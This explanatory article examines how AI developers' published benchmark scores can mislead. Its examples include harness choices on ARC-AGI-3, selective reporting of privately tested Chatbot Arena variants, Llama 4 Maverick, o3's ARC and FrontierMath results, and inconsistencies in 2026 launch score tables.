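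ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's case. The Decoder reports that he considers general settings fair if they are available to all customers and weren't developed for the benchmark, but still rules out harnesses built around the games. He acknowledged that using different settings for different developers could make comparisons unequal, but thought this acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and costs.

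This distinction seems sensible. Someone choosing a model for long tasks in Codex will learn more from the Provider Adapter score. The Standard score is more useful for studying how well a model keeps its own notes, and it can still distinguish between the best models. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to learn any skill as efficiently as a person, should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. It doesn't treat success in either harness as proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most real problems.

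### Later scores

ARC Prize promised in September to report results from both harnesses and label each one. Its *Results*, a summary list that runs to 20 November 2026, gives only one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and doesn't name the harness.

| Model | Date listed (2026) | ARC-AGI-3 score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 7.78 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.16 |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 99.95 |
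| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 72.44 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | 96.37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 97.46 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 97.72 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 99.09 |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 100.00 |

The GPT-6 figure matches Astra's result in the Provider Adapter, while the entries for GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 are still their official July scores, so the list mixes scores from the two harnesses. The later scores above 96% probably also come from the Provider Adapter, but it is less clear which harness produced Sonnet 5.5's 72.44%. That score would put Sonnet about 10 points ahead of Astra in the Standard harness but about 27 points behind in the Provider Adapter.

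## Privately tested model versions and selective reporting

A developer can raise a published score without changing the harness by testing several versions of a model and reporting only the best result. Much of the evidence about this practice comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous chat models and vote for the better one. The site's operator, Arena (formerly LMArena), calculates ratings from these contests (battles).

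Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which a model's chance of beating another depends only on the gap between their ratings. A model that leads another by D points should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the battles between them. A 20-point lead means winning about 53% of the time, and a 100-point lead about 64%. Users would barely notice a 20-point difference, but it can move a model several places on the leaderboard.

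In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million battles and the records of 243 models from 42 providers. They concluded that a few large companies had tested many private versions of their models on Arena and could choose which scores became public. Singh, Nan and several of their co-authors work at Cohere, which competes with those companies and also submits models to Arena.

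### How the researchers found private models

Arena removes battles involving private models from the data it releases, so the team had to look for those models on the site itself. Between January and March 2025, their script collected 5,864 battles. In each one, it asked both models who they were, then asked an easy question, such as what the capital of England is, and voted for a tie. Arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the script is unlikely to have affected the ratings.

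The team attributed 27 private models on the main leaderboard to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. They attributed 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, and found none from academic labs. A separate leaderboard for models that process images had another 16 from Meta. The team could not identify the makers of 14 private models.

A model's answers about its own origin are imperfect evidence of who made it. Seven of the 27 models attributed to Meta had names beginning with "unicorn-engine", and the team had only 18 identifying answers from these seven in total. The answers named Llama, but anyone can modify Meta's open models, and a modified copy might still give that name. Excluding the seven would leave Meta with 20 private models on the main leaderboard, so the finding that it tested heavily doesn't depend on them.

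The count doesn't show how much Meta gained, because Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private models' scores. Developers need some way to choose between checkpoints, and blind public votes are a reasonable way to compare chat models, so private testing isn't improper in itself. It becomes a problem when a company publishes the same score it used to choose the checkpoint.

### The best of 27 equally good models

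Suppose a company submits 27 variants that all have a true rating of 1200. Their measured ratings have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. According to the formula that Singh and colleagues use, this standard deviation is about 347/√n points for a rating based on n votes against equally strong opponents, so 10 points corresponds to about 1,200 votes per variant.

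The highest of the 27 ratings is below x only if all 27 are, so if each rating has probability F(x) of being below x, the highest has probability F(x)²⁷. Each variant has an 84% chance of scoring below 1210, but the chance that all 27 do is 0.84²⁷, or about 1%, so the company is almost certain to get at least one rating above 1210. The highest rating has a median of about 1219.5 and a mean of 1220.

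The best of N equally good variants should score c × σ points too high on average, where σ is the standard deviation of the error in each score and c is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Variants tested | c | Expected excess with a 10-point error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

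Most of the excess comes from the first few variants. Singh and colleagues use √(2 ln N) in place of c, a convenient approximation that is too high when there are this few variants. For 27 variants, it gives an excess of 26 points instead of 20.

In practice, some variants are better than others. Suppose their true ratings also vary around 1200, with a standard deviation of τ. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²), and the expected lead of the top score over the average is c times this standard deviation. On average, a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of this lead is real and the rest is luck. If τ and σ are both 10 points, the top-scoring of 27 variants should score about 1228 and have a true rating of about 1214, so it is better than the average variant, but by only about half as much as its score suggests.

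The company can separate the two effects by rating the winner again using only new votes. The expected rating is then 1200 if all the variants were equally good, and 1214 in the second example. With another 1,200 votes, the new rating would have an error of 10 points, too large to distinguish 1200 from 1214 reliably. About 4,800 new votes would reduce the error to 5 points.

Adding new votes to the old ones is less effective. If the variants were equally good, a winner with 1,200 old votes and 2,000 new ones would still have an expected excess of 20 × 1,200/3,200, or 7.5 points.

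### Simulations and a live test

Singh and colleagues simulated a family of models with an average rating of 1200 and found that testing 20 variants raised the expected best score by about 50 points. A summary in the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, but the main text and appendix both support the lower figure.

The simulated variants differed in quality, so part of the 50-point gain is real. Singh and colleagues count all of it as selection bias, and warn that some bias would remain however many votes Arena collected. But unlimited votes would eliminate measurement error, and the remaining gain would be the winner's true advantage over the average variant. Arena similarly objects in its reply to the paper that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, and that the size of the simulated gain depends on a spread in quality that the researchers chose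 arbitrarily.

Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The calculation above gives 14 points for 50 equally good variants, since the error after 3,000 votes is about 6.3 points. The approximation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 18. The two sides therefore disagree much less about the effect of luck than the argument over 50 or 100 points suggests.

The team also ran a live test in March 2025, submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. This is correct, since each score had a standard error of about 11 points, and noise alone would make two such scores differ by about 12 points on average. But the reply doesn't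 answer the criticism, because a company that can choose to publish the higher of two scores benefits from that noise.

In a second test, the team submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which Cohere had considered strong candidates for release. They scored 1097 and 1059, and nine models ranked between them. This 38-point gap is a little over twice its standard error, so Arena's voters probably preferred the first version. However, the paper describes these as the extremes of the scores the two versions obtained, so the gap may be exaggerated.

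### Which criticisms Arena answered

Singh and colleagues recommended five changes to the leaderboard. The table compares them with the plans and arguments in Arena's reply.

| Recommendation | Arena's response |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | No change. Arena publishes results only for publicly available models |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit, but the policy will state that every provider may test several, subject to capacity |
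| List all the models removed from the site | Arena will mark retired models |
| Remove equal shares of open and proprietary models | No commitment |
| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty in the ratings | Arena defends showing the best models more often, to improve the experience for users |

Arena also planned to label a score "provisional" if the provider had tested more than 10 models in parallel before the release. The label would stay until the released model had 2,000 new votes. This is the only plan that deals directly with lucky scores, but the threshold is too high. With a 10-point error, a company that tested 10 equally good variants would gain about 15 points and avoid the label, while one that tested 27 would gain only 5 points more. Even after these changes, readers would not know how many variants had been tested to get a score.

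Arena responded to the criticism about unequal access by saying that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit private models. It said it had helped Cohere test nine since the start of 2025. This fairly answers the charge that the policy was secret, but Arena also promised to state explicitly that providers may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier wording was unclear. Smaller developers may therefore have had the same rights as Meta without knowing it.

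Private testing also gives a company more of the prompts that Arena's visitors write. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 prompts from Arena, using GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70% Arena data. Scores on MMLU fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%.

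Arena objects that this experiment used a fixed set of prompts and no human voters. The gain may well differ in size on the live site, but fresh votes would not remove it, because the model has become better at answering the kinds of prompts that Arena's visitors write. A high rating could then be accurate but a poor guide to how the model does elsewhere.

### Choosing a different checkpoint for each benchmark

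A company can also publish a misleading set of scores without any measurement error. Suppose it has two checkpoints and two benchmarks.

| | Benchmark 1 (%) | Benchmark 2 (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Checkpoint B | 70 | 72 | 71 |
| Best score on each benchmark | 80 | 72 | 76 |

If the company publishes the bottom row under one model name, the reported average is 76%, although neither checkpoint averages more than 71%. Each score is accurate, but the two scores come from different checkpoints.

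If a company reports the best score that any of its checkpoints achieved on each benchmark, the average of those scores will be at least as high as the best single checkpoint's average. The two are equal only when one checkpoint is the best, or tied for best, on every benchmark. The gap grows if the company tunes each checkpoint for a particular test.

Repeating the measurements wouldn't expose this practice if the company again ran A on the first benchmark and B on the second, since the scores would still be 80% and 72%. An outsider would have to run the released model on both benchmarks. If the company had released B, the first score would drop from 80% to 70% and the second would stay at 72%.

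### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and advertised an Arena rating of 1417 that belonged to a different version of the model. The launch announcement, as quoted by a reader of the newsletter thezvi, attributed the score to "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second on the leaderboard. The version people could download ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

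Luck in choosing among private variants is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, which showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. Its operators said Meta had customised the model to appeal to human voters and should have made this clearer. When Arena adjusted the ratings for length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. That adjustment affects every model on the leaderboard, so the drop doesn't measure how much of the gap between the two Maverick versions came from style.

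Meta had partly disclosed the model's status. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the leaderboard entry had "Experimental" in its name and that the rules did not expressly forbid customised models. But the entry carried no warning that the freely available model was different. Arena promised to change its rules, in a statement that the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) reproduced. Arena also added the released version to the leaderboard, which made the difference in rank public.

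Meta faced a separate accusation of training on benchmark questions. Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* quotes an online post whose writer claimed to have resigned after managers suggested mixing test sets into the later stages of training. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied the accusation and said the company would never do this. He said users had noticed uneven quality because services had not yet set up the new model properly.

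His explanation is plausible for some of the early complaints, since faulty hosting can greatly lower an open model's scores. Grading also caused problems. Artificial Analysis raised its overall score for Scout, the smaller Llama 4 model, from 36 to 43 after it began accepting answers in the form "The best answer is A". But hosting and grading problems don't explain why Meta submitted a specially tuned model to Arena, nor does a denial of training on test questions.

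In a January 2026 interview with the Financial Times, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, gave a more damaging account. He said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better scores. Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged* quotes both remarks. He describes the same practice as in the example above, not training on test questions.

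LeCun was a senior insider, but he may not have seen this happen. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he had recently said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. He was also leaving to start his own company and openly disagreed with Meta's direction. The quoted remarks don't identify the benchmarks or models involved. His account fits what happened on Arena, but it doesn't establish which of Llama 4's other published scores came from a different version.

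### OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, about four months before releasing it. The announcement included results on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

ARC Prize tested the preview on 100 semi-private tasks. The model scored 75.7% when it generated 6 answers per task and 87.5% when it generated 1,024, which took about 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize also disclosed that OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the benchmark's public training set and that nobody had tested a version without that training.

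The benchmark provides those tasks for training, so OpenAI did not break the rules by using them. An OpenAI researcher responded to the criticism and said that the tasks were a tiny part of o3's training data and that the company had done no further tuning for the benchmark. Even so, training on the tasks gave o3 some preparation for the benchmark's format, and the published results don't show how much this helped.

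The model OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium effort. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that this was a different model from the preview. OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and product use and had not trained it on ARC-AGI data. Every released version also used less computation than the preview.

The gap between 87.5% and 53% therefore reflects several changes. The preview's larger run scored 11.8 points higher than its smaller run because it used more computation. The smaller run scored 22.7 points higher than the released model at medium effort. That difference is more than three times its standard error on 100 tasks, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It could come from the preview's training on ARC tasks, the released model's tuning for products, the remaining difference in computation, or a combination of these. Testing a version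 of the preview trained without ARC tasks, at the released model's computing budget, would have separated some of these causes.

ARC Prize disclosed the preview's computation and training alongside its score, which makes this case less misleading than Maverick's. But OpenAI used the name o3 for both the preview and the model it released. Customers who remembered the 87.5% score and bought access to o3 in April got a different model from the one that achieved it.

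### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

OpenAI also announced in December that o3 had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. No earlier model had exceeded 2%. Epoch AI disclosed at about the same time that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this, and Epoch AI later admitted that it should have been more open with them.

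OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and that Epoch was preparing a held-out set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. A developer with the solutions could gain an advantage even without training on them, for example by using the problems to choose between checkpoints or improve its harness. OpenAI's access is a reason for independent testing, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI cheated.

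The released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. The 15-point gap is again too large to be chance. OpenAI used a version of the benchmark with 180 problems, and Epoch AI used a later version with 290. Epoch AI suggested that the different problems, a stronger internal harness or more computation might explain OpenAI's higher score.

More computation probably explains much of the gap between the two scores. OpenAI said in December that its score above 25% came from an aggressive test-time compute setting. According to TechCrunch's coverage of the retest, OpenAI also published a lower score at the time, which was close to Epoch AI's 10%. That lower score was a reasonable forecast of how the released model would do, but the higher one got most of the attention.

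The retest doesn't show whether access to the problems helped the preview, because Epoch AI tested a different model. The released o3 probably hadn't memorised many of the solutions, though, since it would then have scored well above 10%. A more direct check would compare a model's score on the held-out problems with its score on the rest. A model with a 10% success rate would solve about 5 of the 50 held-out problems, and the standard error of its score would be roughly 4 percentage points. The comparison could therefore detect extensive memorisation, but not an advantage of a few points.

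## What published score tables and technical reports disclose

When a company launches a model, it usually publishes a table comparing the model's scores with its competitors'. The company has often run only its own model and taken the other scores from elsewhere, although the table looks like the result of one experiment. Four launches in September 2026 show how companies put these tables together. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash and Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

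### Where competitors' scores come from

In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) compared the four tables and found that the same scores recur across them. Google and Meta explain where they got their scores. Google uses competitors' self-reported figures unless it states otherwise. The same rule appears in *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite*, Google's evaluation notes for an earlier model. For DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks, both companies took competitors' scores from the public DataCurve leaderboard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on Fable 5.1, attributes most competitors' figures to their developers or to public leaderboards.

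OpenAI's launch page has no such general statement, so readers have to infer the sources by matching numbers. Marie did this for Terminal-Bench 4.0, and the same method works for Terminal-Bench-Science, a related set of 70 scientific research tasks. Anthropic published its own results on both benchmarks next to those from the public leaderboards. The last column below gives the figures from OpenAI's page on 5 September.

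| Benchmark and model | Anthropic's run (%) | Leaderboard score cited by Anthropic (%) | OpenAI's table (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 | 55.8 | – | 55.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5 | 42.0 | 44.5 | 44.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Opus 5 | 52.3 | 51.8 | 52.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science, Fable 5.1 | 52.6 | – | 52.6 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science, Fable 5 | 24.7 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
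| Terminal-Bench-Science, Opus 5 | 29.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science, GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 22.4 | 22.4 |

Seven of OpenAI's eight figures match a published source. OpenAI apparently took the Fable 5.1 scores from Anthropic's results and the older models' scores from the leaderboards. Only Opus 5's 52.6% matches neither source. The leaderboards ran the Claude models in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, so even the leaderboard scores come from different harnesses.

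Marie objects that a company can tune the setup for its own new model while using older or less carefully tuned results for competitors. He doesn't object to quoting published scores if the source is clear and the procedure is the same. Quoting can even be fairer than rerunning a competitor's model in an unfamiliar harness.

An agent fails a task on FrontierCode, a benchmark of 150 programming tasks, if it edits files outside the task's scope. OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction to avoid unrelated changes and reported a score of 64.5%. Anthropic found that a similar instruction reduced Fable 5.1's out-of-scope edits, but reported the model's score without it, 63.6%. OpenAI disclosed that it had added the instruction and said the wording, which resembles an instruction in Codex, was not optimised for the benchmark. The instruction alone could account for Astra's 0.9-point lead, and neither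 company published scores for both models with the same prompt.

Rerunning competitors' models removes some of these differences, but the company still has to choose a grader. Anthropic and OpenAI both tested the Claude models on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 clinical conversations. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 as the grader, and OpenAI used GPT-5.4.

| Model | Anthropic's test (%) | OpenAI's test (%) |
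|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 63.3 | 60.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.1 | 58.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8 | 56.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 63.4 |

The Claude models rank in the same order on both tests, but OpenAI's scores for them are 2.4 to 4 points lower than Anthropic's. If OpenAI had copied Anthropic's figures, Astra's lead over Fable 5 would have been 0.1 points instead of 2.5. OpenAI was right to rerun the models, because this meant the same judge scored every model in its table. Outsiders still can't tell whether GPT-5.4 favours answers from OpenAI's models or Opus 4.8 favours answers from Anthropic's.

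Small differences between copied scores can also change a ranking. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* presents Gemini 3.8 Flash as better than most larger frontier models on DeepSWE. Marie gives the model's score as 73.7%. Tabbit's *Google's official benchmarks and reproduction boundaries* (2026) reports that Opus 5 has 74.0% in Google's table, which puts it ahead. OpenAI's table reverses the order, with Opus 5 at 73.7% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 73.8%. The two figures for Opus 5 differ by about a third of one task.

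Meta reported a DeepSWE score of 75.4%, the highest of the four new models, against 74.1% for Astra and 67.4% for Fable 5.1. Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026) notes that the public leaderboard did not include Meta's result on 4 September. Meta had therefore compared a score from its own run with competitors' leaderboard scores. Its lead over Astra was 1.3 points, or one or two tasks. Fable 5.1's low score may partly reflect the grading, because Anthropic found that the hidden tests rejected some valid solutions that did more than the task required.

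### What companies disclose about their own runs

Anthropic's report is the most informative of the four about how the company tested its own model. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, it gives the harness, the reasoning effort, the number of trials and a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points. From the standard error, readers can tell that Astra's 57.9% and Fable 5.1's 55.8% are too close to establish which model is better.

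OpenAI reports each model's highest score across effort levels, and its launch page doesn't give the number of trials for most benchmarks. Choosing the best effort level is another form of the selection described in the previous section. If six effort levels were equally good and each score had a standard error of 2 points, the highest score would be about 2.5 points too high on average. Anthropic normally reports scores at maximum effort, but for FrontierCode it reported Fable 5.1's score at medium effort, where the model did best.

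Google identifies the sources of its competitors' scores but discloses less about its own configurations. Tabbit found that the release materials for Gemini 3.8 Flash left out some of the tools, sampling settings and reasoning settings. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, released earlier in the year, Google (2026) named the harness it used for Terminal-Bench 2.1, the benchmark's default. It ran SWE-bench Pro in an internal version of its Antigravity harness, which outsiders could not reproduce exactly.

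OpenAI's table discloses settings poorly, but it does include unfavourable results. Astra scored 61.2 on Artificial Analysis's overall index, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 60.9 and below Fable 5.1's 65.7. It also trailed all three Claude models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many subjects.

### Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0 tests agents on 108 long tasks using a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard. The four companies published three different scores for Claude Opus 5 on it.

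| Company publishing the score | Score (%) | Tasks and grading | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75.4 | August 2026 tasks with later fixes, including some from Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Google | 75.4 | Same as Anthropic | Copied from Anthropic |
| OpenAI | 70.2 | Subset that works without internet access, with official tasks and grading | The benchmark's developers |
| Meta | 68.3 | Not established | Not established |

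Anthropic's score is the average share of each task's checkpoints that the model completed. Opus 5 scored 39.6% in the same runs on the stricter measure, which counts a task only if the model completes every checkpoint. Confusing the two measures would produce a much larger error than any in the table.

The 5.2-point difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures has two documented causes. Anthropic ran all the tasks and changed some of the setup and grading, while OpenAI ran only the offline subset and rejected Anthropic's changes. Neither company shows how much each difference contributed. Anthropic could find out by recalculating its score on the offline tasks alone, first with its own grading and then with the official version.

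Meta's lower score is harder to explain. Meta takes comparison scores from its own runs, official leaderboards or competitors' announcements, but Marie doesn't say which Meta used here. For the first Muse Spark model, Meta's rule, described in its *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, was to use the more favourable of a competitor's published score and its own reproduction, and to prefer published scores on coding and agent benchmarks. If Meta still followed that rule, it probably chose the 68.3% before Anthropic published the higher figure on 1 September. Meta may have copied the OSWorld 2.0 score that Anthropic reported for Opus 5 in July, which was measured on an earlier version of the tasks.

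The step limit may also differ. Anthropic allowed 500 steps per task, but Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) includes a separate ranking for agents limited to 150. A lower limit could easily reduce a score by several points on such long tasks, though there is no evidence that Meta used one.

The mismatch also affects the comparison between the new models. Astra scored 72.6% on the offline subset, which is 2.4 points above Opus 5 on that subset but below the 75.4% Anthropic reported for Opus 5. Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% under Anthropic's conditions, 2.5 points above Opus 5. Both models therefore improved on Opus 5 by almost the same amount, although Fable 5.1's score is 5.3 points higher than Astra's. Comparing margins over Opus 5 is rough, because Astra might gain more or less than Opus 5 from a change of tasks and grading, but it is better than comparing the two scores directly.

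### Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench

The companies disagree much more about AutomationBench, a benchmark from the software company Zapier in which agents complete business tasks using simulated applications.

| Model | Anthropic (%) | OpenAI (%) | Meta (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9 | 26.9 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6 | 18.1 | 46.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 41.4 | – |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | – | – | 49.4 |

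The lower figure for Opus 5 is well documented. It comes from the benchmark's leaderboard, which uses a private held-out set and gives no credit for partly completed tasks. The figure has been fairly stable. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article about the model's July launch, gives 26.2%.

The source of Meta's 50.3% remains unclear. Tenten took Muse Spark's score from Meta's official comparison card. Opus 5 is ahead on that card, so Meta doesn't seem to have picked a version of the test to make its own model win. Both Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored more than 20 points higher in Meta's table than in Anthropic's. Different tasks or a more lenient scoring rule would explain this better than a fault affecting one model. Meta may have used public tasks, since outsiders normally can't run a private set, or given partial credit. A better harness or a larger budget could also have helped both models.

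Muse Spark 1.3's score in Meta's announcement is 8 points higher than Astra's in OpenAI's, but Astra appears to be the stronger model on these tasks. Astra scored 14.5 points above Opus 5 in OpenAI's table, while Muse Spark scored 0.9 points below Opus 5 in Meta's.

### Revisions and subsets under one name

Scores can differ widely between versions of the same benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to Tenten, and 37.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Gemini 3.8 Flash had self-reported scores of 89.4% to 90.8% on version 2.1 but reached only 19.1% on version 4.0. An announcement that said only "Terminal-Bench" could therefore show the two models as roughly equal or Sol 18 points ahead, depending on the version used.

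Version 4.0 has 66 tasks, many in science and advanced engineering, and longer time limits than earlier versions. Anthropic says these changes make the score less dependent on the harness and the computer's resources. A new version can thus improve a benchmark but make its scores impossible to compare with earlier ones.

Companies also make their own changes. OpenAI's use of 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for o3 was one case, and Anthropic's latest report has several more:

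- On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild existing programs, Anthropic used 166 of the 200 tasks. It left out those in which the original program failed more than 10% of its own tests, and it removed the six-hour time limit.
- On BenchCAD, where models write code for three-dimensional designs, Anthropic used a random 1,000 of the 17,900 files. It also corrected a prompt that had swapped the camera positions and accepted some answers that the official grader rejected.
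- On CritPt, a physics benchmark, experts rewrote 31 of the 71 problems because of ambiguities, missing information or typing errors.

These changes are defensible, and Anthropic explains each of them. It also renamed the physics benchmark CritPT-Corrected, so readers can tell that its scores aren't comparable with the ordinary ones, but it didn't rename BenchCAD. OpenAI copied Anthropic's BenchCAD scores into its table with a footnote about the modifications, but didn't mention that Anthropic used a subset.

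The subset probably matters little, since Anthropic has found that scores on it stay within one point of scores on the full set. Tools matter far more, as Fable 5.1 scored 84.3% on BenchCAD when it could inspect and test its designs and 43.7% when it couldn't.

### The scores OpenAI changed after launching Astra

OpenAI revised its table within hours of publishing it. TNW describes changes to five scores, which Fortune found by comparing archived copies of the page.

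| Score | Change | Effect on Astra's apparent advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's hallucination rate | 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2% | Larger, then restored |
| Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath | 87.8% to 78%, then 83% | Larger |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench | 5.5% to 11.5% | Smaller |
| Two Claude scores on HealthBench Professional | Both raised | Smaller |

Three of the five revisions TNW lists made Astra's advantage smaller, so the list doesn't support TNW's conclusion that the changes mostly favoured OpenAI. A sixth change, made before publication, did favour Astra. The draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, and the published page gave 99.9%. These scores match ARC Prize's results at maximum and high effort respectively, so OpenAI apparently replaced the maximum-effort score with the higher score from high effort.

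The name ExploitBench also refers to two different benchmarks. On the standard one, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. The revised figures come from an internal version that OpenAI built from 20 recent flaws, of which Sol exploited an average of 1.1 before the revision and 2.3 after it. OpenAI attributes the lower figure to a limit of 300 turns, which customers would not face. TNW reports that the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers cannot buy. These statements could both be true, in which case neither figure describes the product well.

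By 5 September, OpenAI's page had 5.5% in the table and 11.5% in a footnote. It also gave 87.8% for Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath, though TNW says the figure had settled at 83%. Other figures may have changed too, since Marie quotes 42.0% and 52.3% from the Terminal-Bench 4.0 row, which had 44.5% and 52.6% on 5 September.

OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the checkpoint, the harness and the run. This may explain why its staff had several results to choose from, but it doesn't explain why anyone replaced a published score, and it is a poor explanation for a drop of almost ten points in a competitor's score. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI offers a more innocent explanation, which is that teams are still settling checkpoints, harnesses and grading in the last hours before a launch. He suggests that companies say what changed whenever they revise a figure.

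Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. They also found that OpenAI's technical report doesn't give the number of items in the hallucination benchmark, which is needed to interpret the change from 4.2% to 2%. That change would be about two answers on a 100-item test, which could easily be due to chance, but 22 answers on a 1,000-item test, which would need a better explanation.

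### Release reports for open models

Launch tables from four large companies may not be typical. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, audited 40 reports on open-weight models. He drew them at random from the 64 eligible reports linked in the documentation of Hugging Face's widely used transformers library in November 2026.

Developers reran the comparison models in one setup for only 8 of the 40 reports. For another 22, they copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports, and 8 reports included an evaluation by a third party. This is a poor result, because developers of open models can often download competing models and test them. Türkoğlu accepts that copying is sometimes the only option and asks developers to mark the copied scores. The report on Mistral 7B, a model released in 2023, shows that rerunning is feasible, since its developers ran every comparison model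 through their own evaluation software.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read and classified the reports for the audit, and Grok 4.7 settled their disagreements. No person had checked the results, which is an unusual weakness. A program confirmed that each quotation the models relied on appeared in the report, but not that they had understood it correctly. The two main models agreed well on the questions about evaluation, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

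Disclosure may be worse than these counts suggest. Türkoğlu could not include 80 of the library's 171 model designs because they linked to no paper, and these are the least documented designs in the library. The sample covers reports from 2020 onwards but contains only two from 2026, so it can't show whether practice improved this year. It also doesn't include closed models such as Astra or Fable 5.1.

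### Whether self-reported scores match independent tests

A copied score can still be accurate. Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own results for eight models, each from a different developer.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
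| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare. Llama 4 Maverick's published score was close, despite the controversy over its Arena rating. Mistral had not published a score of its own, so Epoch AI used one from a third party that Mistral had endorsed.

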